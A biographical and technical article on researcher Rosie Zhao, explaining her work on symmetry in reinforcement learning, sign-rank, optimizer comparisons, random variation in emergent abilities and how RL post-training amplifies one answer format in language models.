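# Rosie Zhao: education, career and research on how language models are trained

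## Education, early research and position at Harvard

Rosie Zhao is a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard University who studies how language models, the systems behind chatbots, change as they train. Her best-known paper, the co-written "Echo Chamber" (2025), found that reinforcement learning tends to amplify one style of answer that a model had learned earlier in its training. Before that, she worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning and on a problem in theoretical computer science.

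A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of what it can do comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Post-training then changes how the model answers, using worked examples, human preferences or rewards. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning (RL). A system tries actions or answers, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. RL is much older than chatbots, and in Zhao's first papers the systems being trained controlled a simulated pendulum or played video games.

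Her later experiments also depend on how a training run works. At each step, a computer measures the model's error and the gradient of that error, which is how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different parameters.

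### From McGill to Harvard

Zhao earned her bachelor's and master's degrees at McGill University in Montreal. Her homepage names Prakash Panangaden as her supervisor there. Much of Panangaden's research concerns bisimulation, the theory of when two systems count as behaving alike, and her thesis grew out of that tradition. Panangaden's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the thesis as *Continuous homomorphisms and leveraging symmetries in policy gradient algorithms for Markov decision processes*, dated August 2022. She also belonged to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, during those years, and Mila's *Rosie Zhao* page now lists her as an alumna.

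She has interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at ServiceNow Research, the research arm of a business software company. Her Kempner Institute profile lists both internships without dates. On her ServiceNow Research page, which lists her as a visiting researcher, she writes that she will start at Harvard in autumn 2022, so she probably wrote the text earlier that year.

At Harvard she joined the Machine Learning Foundations Group, where the professors Boaz Barak and Sham Kakade advise her. As of late August 2026, the Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, listed her as a PhD student and a Kempner Graduate Fellow. It chose her as one of 15 new fellows in 2024, according to Harvard University's *Kempner Institute announces recipients of 2024 Graduate Fellowships* (2024). The 2024 fellowships included funding through the fourth year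 of graduate school. The Kempner Institute's *Graduate Fellowship* page now lists four years of stipend, tuition, health insurance and fees, along with mentoring and research that does not depend on an advisor's grants. Fellows also get time on one of the largest academic computing clusters for machine learning, which may matter as much as the stipend to Zhao because her experiments involve training many models from scratch.

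### Symmetry in decision problems

One of Zhao's earliest papers, from November 2020, deals with policy gradient methods. These methods improve a policy, which is a learner's rule for choosing actions, by adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. They can settle at a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere, and it is usually hard to predict where they will end up. *A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models* (McCracken, Daniels et al., 2020) constructs problems simple enough to solve exactly and uses the theory of random walks to analyse how likely the method is to settle at each local maximum. Zhao was the third of six authors.

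In her master's work, she studied when a learner can replace a hard problem with a smaller one without losing anything. She modeled these problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

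A corridor has five cells numbered −2 to 2, with the exit at 0. A walker moves one cell left or right at a time and collects a reward of 1 for stepping into the exit. The two halves mirror each other, so moving right from −1 is equivalent to moving left from 1. The problem can therefore be described using only the distance from the exit and the moves "towards" and "away", which reduces the five cells to three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best achievable value is 1 at distance 1 and 0.9 at distance 2, as in the full corridor. The solution to the smaller problem is to move towards the exit, which in the full corridor means going right in the left half and left in the right half.

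The translation from the big problem to the small one is an MDP homomorphism. It consists of a map *f* from states to abstract states and, for each state *s*, a map *g*ₛ from actions to abstract actions. These maps must satisfy two conditions:

- The reward for action *a* in state *s* equals the reward for the abstract action *g*ₛ(*a*) in the abstract state *f*(*s*).
- The probability of landing anywhere in a group of states that *f* merges equals the probability, in the small problem, of moving to the merged state.

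Researchers call translating the policy back to the original problem "lifting" it. The action map has to depend on the state, which gives homomorphisms an advantage over ordinary bisimulation, which compares states one action at a time. Bisimulation would treat −1 and 1 as different states, because moving "right" reaches the exit from one and leads away from it from the other.

Zhao was on a master's scholarship from Canada's science research council when she, as second author, published a paper with Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) extended MDP homomorphisms to continuous states and actions. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto's 2001 definition applied only to problems with finitely many states and actions, so it did not cover a robot joint, which can take any angle and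 apply any torque within a range.

Their first result is that a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in the same state, has the same value in the small problem as its lifted version has in the original. The second result, the homomorphic policy gradient theorem, is more useful for training. It shows that a gradient computed in the small problem is a correct gradient for the original, so a learner can add it to the gradient computed in the original and update one policy with both. In practice the learner has to discover the homomorphism while learning the policy, so the equality holds only approximately. The extra gradient may be less noisy but somewhat biased.

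The 2022 proof required each action map to be invertible. An invertible map can relabel actions, as in the corridor, but it cannot discard any. Suppose a car has to climb out of a valley whose shape is the same all the way along. Driving sideways changes nothing, so a good abstraction would drop the sideways control. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) removed the invertibility requirement by using stochastic policies, which choose actions at random from a distribution. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024. Zhao is one of its three equal first authors and describes it as the culmination of her master's work.

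Lifting is the difficult part. In a finite problem, one can divide the probability of an abstract action equally among the real actions that correspond to it, but in a continuous problem there may be infinitely many of them, and equal shares no longer make sense in general. Panangaden and colleagues used two classical theorems of functional analysis (Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation) to prove that a suitable distribution over real actions always exists under mild conditions. The proof does not show how to find that distribution, so their algorithm trains two separate policies, one for each problem, and penalises differences in the mean and spread of their abstract actions.

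Both papers used the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated physics tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On 14 tasks learned from camera images, with 10 random seeds, the deterministic version did slightly better overall than DrQ-v2, then a state-of-the-art method, and the stochastic version did about as well. The results varied by task in a way that fits the theory. On the cart-and-pole and pendulum tasks, where the mirror symmetry is obvious, the method beat DrQ-v2 even without altering its training images as DrQ-v2 does. On harder running tasks, it matched DrQ-v2 or did slightly worse. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also gave two rival methods networks with considerably more parameters than their own, and their method still matched or beat them, so extra network capacity does not explain the gains.

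The learned maps also reflected the pendulum's symmetry. Reversing the angle, speed and push together gives an equivalent situation, and the algorithm assigned such pairs the same abstract action. Panangaden and colleagues then built new tasks with continuous symmetries, including the valley with the redundant sideways control and a cylinder that the learner must rotate into position. The stochastic version beat the deterministic one on these tasks, as expected from the theory. Because the tasks were designed around the symmetry, the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how many practical control problems have symmetries worth exploiting.

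### A conjecture about sign-rank

Zhao's work in theoretical computer science produced a conjecture that other researchers have since refuted. It concerns the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows from which one can build all the others, and a looser measure called sign-rank. The sign-rank of a matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1 is the smallest rank of any matrix of real numbers with the same pattern of signs. Geometrically, it is the smallest number of dimensions in which each row can be a point and each column a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, with the sign of each entry recording whether the point lies inside the half-space. The two measures can differ greatly. An identity matrix with a million rows has rank one million, but replacing its zeros with −1s gives a matrix with sign-rank 3.

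The *k*-Hamming distance matrix has one row and one column for every string of *n* bits. An entry is +1 if its row and column strings differ in exactly *k* places, and −1 otherwise. For *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, the row for 000 has +1 in the columns for 001, 010 and 100. In *Lower Bound Methods for Sign-rank and their Limitations* (2022), Zhao and four co-authors (Hatami, Hatami, Pires and Tao) conjectured that for *k* = 1 the matrix's sign-rank grows without limit as the strings get longer.

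The conjecture addressed an open question, whether a large margin forces a small sign-rank, which had consequences for learning theory and for the study of how much two parties must communicate to compute something together. An arrangement of points and half-spaces has a large margin if no point is close to any boundary, however many dimensions the arrangement needs. For a fixed *k*, Hamming distance matrices keep a large margin at every string length, so the conjecture, if true, would have shown that a large margin does not force a small sign-rank. Zhao and her co-authors also proved that none of the three known methods for showing that a sign-rank is large could establish their conjecture.

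It turned out to be false. In May 2025, Göös, Harms and colleagues proved in *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* that the sign-rank is at most 2^O(*k*), a bound that does not depend on the length of the strings.

The original conjecture, the case *k* = 1, has a short refutation. Each bit position gets its own arrow of length 1 in the plane, and each string sits at the sum of the arrows for its 1s. If the directions avoid a few coincidences, two strings are at distance 1 exactly when they are neighbours, meaning they differ in one bit. The matrix whose entries are the squared distance minus 1 is therefore zero exactly where the strings are neighbours. Its rank is at most 4, because the squared distance between points in a plane is a short formula in their coordinates. Squaring every entry gives a matrix of rank at most 16. Subtracting each squared entry from a tiny positive constant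 adds at most 1 to the rank, and makes the entries positive for neighbours and negative for all other pairs. The sign-rank is therefore at most 17, however long the strings are.

This argument fails at *k* = 2. Göös and colleagues avoided the problem by first treating "differ in at least *k* places" and then combining two such conditions to obtain "exactly *k*".

The other theorems in the 2022 paper still stand. To get from a pattern of zeros to a pattern of signs, the refutation generalises one of them, which Zhao and her co-authors had proved for a narrower case. Göös and colleagues gave several reasons why they considered the conjecture sensible. They left open the wider question of whether a large margin always means a small sign-rank.

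### Training dynamics and collaborators

Zhao's next RL paper was closer to what she would study at Harvard, because it examined what happens inside a network over a long training run. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues trained a single agent on a repeating sequence of Atari games. When the agent returned to a game, it usually learned more slowly than before, and fewer and fewer units in its network stayed active. Changing the activation function so that each unit passes on negative as well as positive signals eased the problem. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) later approached the phenomenon from theory and cited the 2023 study.

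Since then, Zhao has published mostly with a fairly small group of co-authors. Kakade co-wrote nine of the 12 entries in her ML Anthology bibliography, *Zhao, Rosie*, which counts some workshop versions separately. The other three are the two homomorphism papers and the plasticity paper. Barak co-wrote one of the 12, a study of chance variation in training. Depen Morwani, who became a Kempner fellow in the same year as Zhao, shares six entries with her, most of them on optimizers. Nikhil Vyas and David Brandfonbrener also worked on the optimizer papers. Naomi Saphra worked with Zhao and Kakade on a study of how abilities emerge as models grow. Zhao has also written about reinforcement learning for language models with Eran Malach and Samy Jelassi, and about the values that such models display with Sonia Murthy and Tomer Ullman.

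Zhao describes her research interests on her homepage and in her institutional profiles, but takes no position there on AI risk or policy. She calls her subject "the scientific study of deep learning". Her published arguments about how models learn are from joint papers and are shared with her co-authors. In July 2024 she announced one of these papers, a comparison of optimizers for language models, on her homepage and pointed readers to a blog post and a Twitter thread about it.

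## Training experiments on optimizers and random variation

Adam is the optimizer used to train most language models. Zhao and four co-authors tested it against other optimizers to see whether its wide use is justified, and she announced the comparison in July 2024. Pretraining is expensive, so an optimizer that reached the same quality in fewer steps would make large models cheaper to train.

### How SGD and Adam work

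The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it takes the gradient *g* from a small batch of examples and moves every parameter *w* against it:

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

The learning rate *η* sets the step size and is the same for every parameter. In practice, SGD usually uses momentum, which replaces *g* with a running average of recent gradients.

Adam, which dates from 2015, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

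- *m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*
- *v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²
- *w* ← *w* − *ηm* / (√*v* + *ε*)

The constants *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages during the first few steps. Most laboratories use a variant, AdamW, that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

Dividing by √*v* gives each parameter its own step size. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another has one of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.00001, while Adam moves both by about 0.01. Gradients in a language model can differ this much because some words are far more common than others, and the parameters that produce a rare word get a useful signal only occasionally. If a gradient keeps changing sign, Adam's steps shrink, because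 *m* averages out near zero but *v* does not.

### The optimizer comparison

*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared SGD and Adam with three other optimizers. Adafactor saves memory by storing only row and column averages of *v*. Signum moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of *m* to set the direction. Lion, a close relative of Signum, was found by an automated search over update rules. Zhao is the first of five authors, but four of them contributed equally and put their names in random order. The paper appeared at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, in 2025.

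They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The smallest model trained for 25,000 steps on 3.3 billion tokens. They tried a series of learning rates, each about three times the last, from 0.0001 to 1 for Adam and across similarly wide ranges for the other optimizers. They then kept the best learning rate and varied momentum. On the smallest model, they also varied the other settings one at a time.

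The sweeps were meant to find each optimizer's best result and to measure how much worse the result gets when a setting is wrong. This sensitivity matters at large scale because training a huge model dozens of times to find the right learning rate is too expensive.

Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum were about equal on both counts at all four model sizes. SGD was clearly worse, even with the higher momentum it needed. The best learning rate for Adam was 0.00316 on the smallest model and 0.001 on the others, while Signum's was 0.000316 at every size, so a fair comparison requires tuning each optimizer separately. Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.98 made little difference except with SGD. Changing the other default settings lowered validation loss, the model's error on text not used in training, by at most 0.02. Training the smallest model four times longer, or removing two components that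 stabilise training, did not change the ranking.

The result for Signum is surprising because Signum discards the size of the average gradient. The explanation is that Adam's step equals Signum's multiplied by |*m*|/√*v*. When *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal, *m* and *v* weight past gradients identically, and the two optimizers behaved almost identically in the experiments. The usual values for language models, 0.9 and 0.95, are close to equal. Adam's one advantage was that, with *β*₂ fixed at 0.95, it was less sensitive to a badly chosen *β*₁.

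### Which parts of a network need adaptive steps

Zhao and colleagues then tested where Adam's adaptive step sizes matter. They built a coarser version, Adalayer, that stores one average squared gradient for each layer instead of each parameter. It performed better than SGD but worse than Adam, and it was more sensitive to the learning rate.

The problem was in the last layer, which scores every possible next token. When the researchers used a separate average for the weights behind each token's score, the corrected version recovered most of Adam's performance and stability. Its step sizes varied by several orders of magnitude between tokens but were very similar across the large matrices in the rest of the network.

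This suggested that plain SGD might be good enough for those matrices. Using adaptive steps only in the last layer worked better than using SGD throughout, but training still broke down at high learning rates. This happened because LayerNorm, a set of small components that rescale signals inside the network, needed much smaller steps than the matrices. With adaptive steps in both the last layer and LayerNorm, and SGD everywhere else, the models roughly matched the corrected Adalayer. Using adaptive steps only in the matrices did not work, even though the matrices hold most of the parameters.

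These hybrids used one learning rate for the SGD part and a separate, fixed one for the adaptive part, which could itself have made them stable. So the researchers then tested a single learning rate. They passed 1,000 batches through an untrained model to estimate a step size for each layer, then froze those estimates everywhere except in the last layer and LayerNorm. The 150-million-parameter model almost matched the corrected Adalayer, and the 300-million-parameter model came close to Adam's best result. When they also froze the estimates for the last layer or LayerNorm, training became unstable.

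A small gap to full Adam remained in most of these experiments, so adaptive steps in the matrices still help a little. Adam uses memory to store a value of *v* for every parameter, but most of those values seem to do little. The study was limited to one dataset, mostly one batch size and two variants of the architecture. It also changed settings one at a time, which can miss combinations that work better together.

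### SOAP and the search for something better than Adam

All the optimizers in the comparison rescale parameters one by one. Zhao and her co-authors concluded that such methods had little left to gain, and that improvements would probably have to come from methods that treat a layer's weights as a matrix. Shampoo, from 2018, is one of these. For a layer with gradient matrix *G*, it accumulates *GG*ᵀ in a matrix *L* and *G*ᵀ*G* in a matrix *R*, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together. It then updates the weights *W* by

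*W* ← *W* − *ηL*^(−1/4) *G R*^(−1/4)

Unlike Adam, this can correct for a direction in which many parameters have to move together. But computing the roots of *L* and *R* is slow, so in practice Shampoo computes them only every few steps and uses outdated values in between.

In *SOAP*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) proved that an idealised form of Shampoo is equivalent to running Adafactor in a rotated coordinate system whose axes are the eigenvectors of *L* and *R*. The SOAP optimizer therefore rotates the gradient into Shampoo's coordinates, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. It recomputes the axes only occasionally (every ten steps in the main experiments) but updates Adam's averages at every step, which reduces the harm from outdated axes. On models with 360 million and 660 million parameters and batches of 2 million tokens, SOAP needed at least 40% fewer steps and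 35% less time than AdamW. With batches of 256,000 tokens, the savings fell to about 25% and 15%. Zhao is the paper's third author.

Later comparisons support the general idea but show smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers separately on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest were all matrix methods, including SOAP and Muon. Muon evens out the strength of the momentum matrix in all directions and doesn't store squared gradients. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters SOAP and Muon were only about 1.1 times as fast. Many earlier claims of doubled speed came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW almost twice as fast. Wen and colleagues noted that the SOAP paper was one of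 the few to tune its baseline independently. In their tests, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW, which agrees with the 2024 comparison.

They also extrapolated their results to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But in experiments at the chip company NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that both Muon and SOAP beat AdamW on models with billions of parameters. With very large batches, the original SOAP's outdated axes made an 8-billion-parameter training run diverge, so the researchers had to recompute the axes at every step using the current gradient. With that change and a better way of estimating *L* and *R*, SOAP slightly outperformed Muon.

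Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. NVIDIA's batches started at about 25 million tokens, far above the sizes in most academic tests, and SOAP's developers had already found that its advantage grows with batch size. But Khona and colleagues also used a matching rule to transfer learning rates between optimizers, whereas Wen's team tuned each optimizer separately, so the AdamW baseline in the NVIDIA study may have been somewhat weaker than it could have been. Lower loss also did not improve results on every test. The largest model in the NVIDIA study, with 72 billion parameters, scored higher on coding with Muon than with AdamW but lower on mathematics.

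SOAP's main problem is now the memory and time it needs. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (November 2026), it reached the lowest loss on a 760-million-parameter model, 2.791 against 2.806 for Muon and 2.847 for AdamW. But it used 4.5 times as much optimizer memory as AdamW and took 2.3 times as long per step. Muon used half as much optimizer memory as AdamW and took 15% longer per step, which may be why it has been adopted more widely than SOAP. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), AdamW is still the standard optimizer for language models, but the evidence in pretraining favours Muon, which the Chinese Kimi K2 models use.

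### Does chance change what a network learns?

A better optimizer gets a model to a given loss sooner. Two of Zhao's earlier papers with the Harvard group instead examine the random parts of training, and suggest that these often have less effect on what a model learns than one might expect.

Training is random partly because each gradient is computed from a small batch of examples, which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. When a network goes through the same data many times, this noise often leads to a better final model. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found no such benefit when training uses each example only once, as language-model pretraining mostly does. On two image tasks and one language task, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. When the researchers switched a run from small batches to large ones,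 its loss dropped quickly and then followed nearly the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used large batches from the start. They call their explanation the "golden path" hypothesis, which holds that noise slows training but doesn't change the path it follows. They proved a version of it for simple quadratic losses, but there are also simple examples where it fails. Small batches remain useful because each step takes less compute. Zhao is third of six authors and one of four equal contributors. Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, reports that Kempner researchers have since used quadratic models to predict the effects of batch size and learning rate in real pretraining.

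The other paper proves which solution is best in a small case and then checks that training finds it. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), with Zhao as fourth of five authors, studies addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 if the clock has 12 hours. Other researchers had found that networks learn to do this with waves, although many other solutions exist. The paper's explanation is that waves give the largest margin. The margin is the smallest gap, across all questions, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, for weights of a fixed total size. The theorem covers clocks with a prime number *p* of hours and networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons that square their input. In every such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's weights follow cosine waves of a single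 frequency, and all (*p* − 1)/2 frequencies occur.

For *p* = 71, there are 35 frequencies. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a small penalty on large weights, the margin approached the predicted maximum and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency. In networks with ReLU, a more common kind of neuron, about 90% of a typical neuron's strength was in one frequency. The experiment was needed because the theorem describes the ideal solution as the penalty approaches zero but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

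### Random scaling and the dispute over emergence

In other tasks, runs that differ only in their random seeds do produce different results. Zhao's work on this variation bears on a dispute about large language models. As models grow, their overall loss falls smoothly, but their scores on some tests stay near zero and then rise sharply. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described these jumps as "emergent" abilities that appear only at a certain scale. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the jumps are a mirage created by how researchers score the tests.

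The mirage argument can be illustrated with a 40-digit answer that counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, that rises to 67%. A modest, steady improvement therefore looks like a sudden jump, which would disappear under a measure that gives partial credit. By Schaeffer's own count, however, about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in a large benchmark stayed abrupt even with partial credit.

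*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation. An individual model either learns the skill or fails to, but the probability of learning it can change gradually with scale. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they see the jump but not the gradual change in probability. Zhao and Tian Qin are equal first authors of the paper, which they revised in February 2026. ML Anthology also lists a 2024 workshop version by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade.

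Suppose a run that learns some skill scores 85% and a run that fails scores 5%. At five increasing model sizes, the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the average score over many runs rises in a straight line: 13%, 29%, 45%, 61% and 77%. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size might get 5%, 5%, 85%, 85% and 85%, and conclude that the skill emerges at the third size, while another might see the same jump at the fourth. With these numbers, 57% of such series would show exactly one jump and no later drop, even though the chance of success rises steadily.

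To test the idea, the researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answers backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit, because earlier work had shown that this makes longer sums learnable. At each model size, the researchers trained 200 models with different random seeds. At many sizes the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of models above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

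The successful group appeared abruptly once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (parallel units) in each layer. This was the only real threshold, and Zhao and colleagues read it as the minimum capacity for the task. It partly supports the case for emergence, but it came well before the size at which most runs succeeded, and a single run at each size would have put it in the wrong place. In a similar experiment on counting, the average score fell before it rose again as models of a fixed depth became wider. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the successful models kept improving throughout.

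### The test on a pretrained model

Hundreds of small models are affordable, but hundreds of full pretraining runs are not. For a more realistic test, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

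| Share of MMLU in the training data | Scores across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 20% or more | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model was not producing a valid answer. The jump was mostly in the ability to answer in the required form, with some recovered knowledge. Answering in the required form is a narrower skill than the word "emergence" suggests, although other researchers have traced the jumps on this kind of test to the same cause. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around 25% or above in every run with 10% MMLU data. It also went through the data five times instead of two, so its size may not explain the whole difference.

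The two groups did not merge under a continuous measure, as they should have if the mirage account were enough. For addition, the researchers measured each model's largest loss on any single token of an answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves, and still found two groups. For MMLU, they used the loss on the test questions, and at 10% MMLU data a standard statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (*p* < 0.001). The loss also showed groups among the weakest models that were not visible in the accuracy scores. The ordinary training loss of the 80 models, however, formed one smooth peak. This fits the earlier finding about batch noise, since models can perform similarly on average and still differ on a particular skill.

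The evidence against the mirage account is strong for these tasks, but it does not show that most reported jumps have the same cause. The Qwen experiment also only imitates independent pretraining, because all 80 runs started with the same earlier layers and so with most of what the model had already learned. Models pretrained separately from scratch could vary more, or in different ways.

A third experiment avoids that problem on a small scale. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", and produces an ungrammatical question. The question examples in training fitted both rules. With one data mixture, three-layer models scored around 70%, without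 splitting into clear groups. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which rule they learned.

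## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning after pretraining

A pretrained language model usually has several ways of answering the same question, and reinforcement learning can change how often it uses each one. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Alexandru Meterez and colleagues, April 2025) traces this change in models that answer mathematical questions. Zhao and Meterez are equal first authors.

Most research on RL for language models starts from models whose pretraining data is secret. For example, many studies use the Qwen models, whose developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code they trained on. If a Qwen model begins to check its own work after RL, outsiders can't tell whether it learned the habit from RL or from its pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues therefore pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public data.

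Nearly all their mixtures included two collections of mathematical documents and code. To these they added different amounts of three question-and-answer datasets, each with its own output format:

| Dataset | Problems | Source of the solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code between special tags |
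| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Step-by-step prose with a boxed answer |

In one TinyGSM problem, a shopper buying oranges at $0.75 each has $18 and is $9 short. The solution copies the question into the function, adds 18 and 9, divides by 0.75 and returns 36. The researchers could tell which dataset an answer resembled by searching its text for the function's name or the tags. They counted everything else as prose, so that category is a little looser than the other two.

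They then ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no separate reward for format.

### Three ways to train on rewards

The main method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes several answers to each question, eight in this study, while a second network estimates how much reward to expect. The advantage *A* measures how much better an answer did than that estimate. PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse ones less likely, by maximising the average of

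min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*)

Here *r* is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps *r* within the stated range. With *ε* = 0.2, as in these experiments, making a good token more than 20% more likely does not increase PPO's objective any further. This limits how much any one batch of answers changes the model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use the second network and instead compares each answer with the others to the same question. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the two correct answers count as better than expected and the other six as worse. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards.

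Both methods can include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the base model. Roughly, training then maximises

average reward − *β* × average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*_base(*y*))

where *π*(*y*) and *π*_base(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to an answer *y*. The averages run over answers from the trained model. If it gives an answer ten times the base model's probability, the logarithm is 2.3. At the study's default *β* of 0.001, that costs 0.0023, which is tiny beside a reward of 1.

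Expert iteration is simpler. The model writes 64 answers to each training question, and the researchers discard the wrong ones and the duplicates, then train the base model to imitate the rest. In the next round, the improved model writes the answers, but training starts again from the original base model.

### How one format takes over

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets first answered in a mixture of formats. Within the first epoch of PPO (one pass through the training questions), it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format. Its pass@1, the share of questions it got right with a single answer, rose most during the same period. Majority@64, which takes the most common of 64 answers, improved by about five percentage points. But pass@64, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 64, fell slightly towards the end.

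A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@64 falls. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is above 99%. If training raises the first question to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 drops to 50%.

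Making the KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 steady, with about the same pass@1. Removing the penalty gave results similar to the default.

PPO could make a model favor a format that was not its most common one at the start. A model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 initially gave 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but PPO moved it to TinyGSM's format within an epoch.

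An example with invented accuracies shows how this can happen. Suppose TinyGSM answers are right 40% of the time, OpenMathInstruct1 answers are right 20% of the time, and the remaining tenth of answers are never right. Out of 100 answers, about 12 are correct OpenMathInstruct1 answers and about 11 are correct TinyGSM answers. But OpenMathInstruct1's accuracy is below the overall average of 23.6%, while TinyGSM's is above it. Training on advantages therefore tends to make OpenMathInstruct1 answers less common and TinyGSM answers more common.

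RL does not reliably find the most accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four copies to eight, the new model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but PPO moved it almost completely to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Its accuracy dropped during the switch and ended below that of the model with four copies. The researchers call this a failure mode. Runs that differ only in their random seeds can settle on different solutions, so repeated runs would be needed to find out how sharp the boundary between the two outcomes is.

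Model size also changed the result. With all three datasets, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to prose, although at the start prose was its rarest format and less accurate than its TinyGSM code. It still finished with higher accuracy than the small model had reached with TinyGSM code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to reason correctly in natural language. A format's initial accuracy may be a poor predictor of how much it can improve.

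Choosing a format accounted for only part of the gain. A small model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved under PPO, and its answers became more regular in details such as the quotation marks around the copied question. Models pretrained on mixtures with more copies of TinyGSM gained more from RL and had higher final scores. With eight copies, the model scored almost 60% on GSM8K's test questions after PPO.

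GRPO also drove models towards a single format, but less smoothly. Accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering, and it never recovered in the model pretrained on eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Expert iteration shifted the format only mildly and did worse than PPO. The model pretrained on eight copies of TinyGSM was still below 45% accuracy after three rounds. The researchers suspect that restarting from the base model each round slows the shift, which might make the method useful for preserving variety.

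### Transfer to harder problems

Zhao and colleagues also tested the larger models on problems much harder than those used for RL. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a difficult American high-school competition. The table gives scores before and after PPO training on GSM8K. "MMQA" is another question-and-answer dataset.

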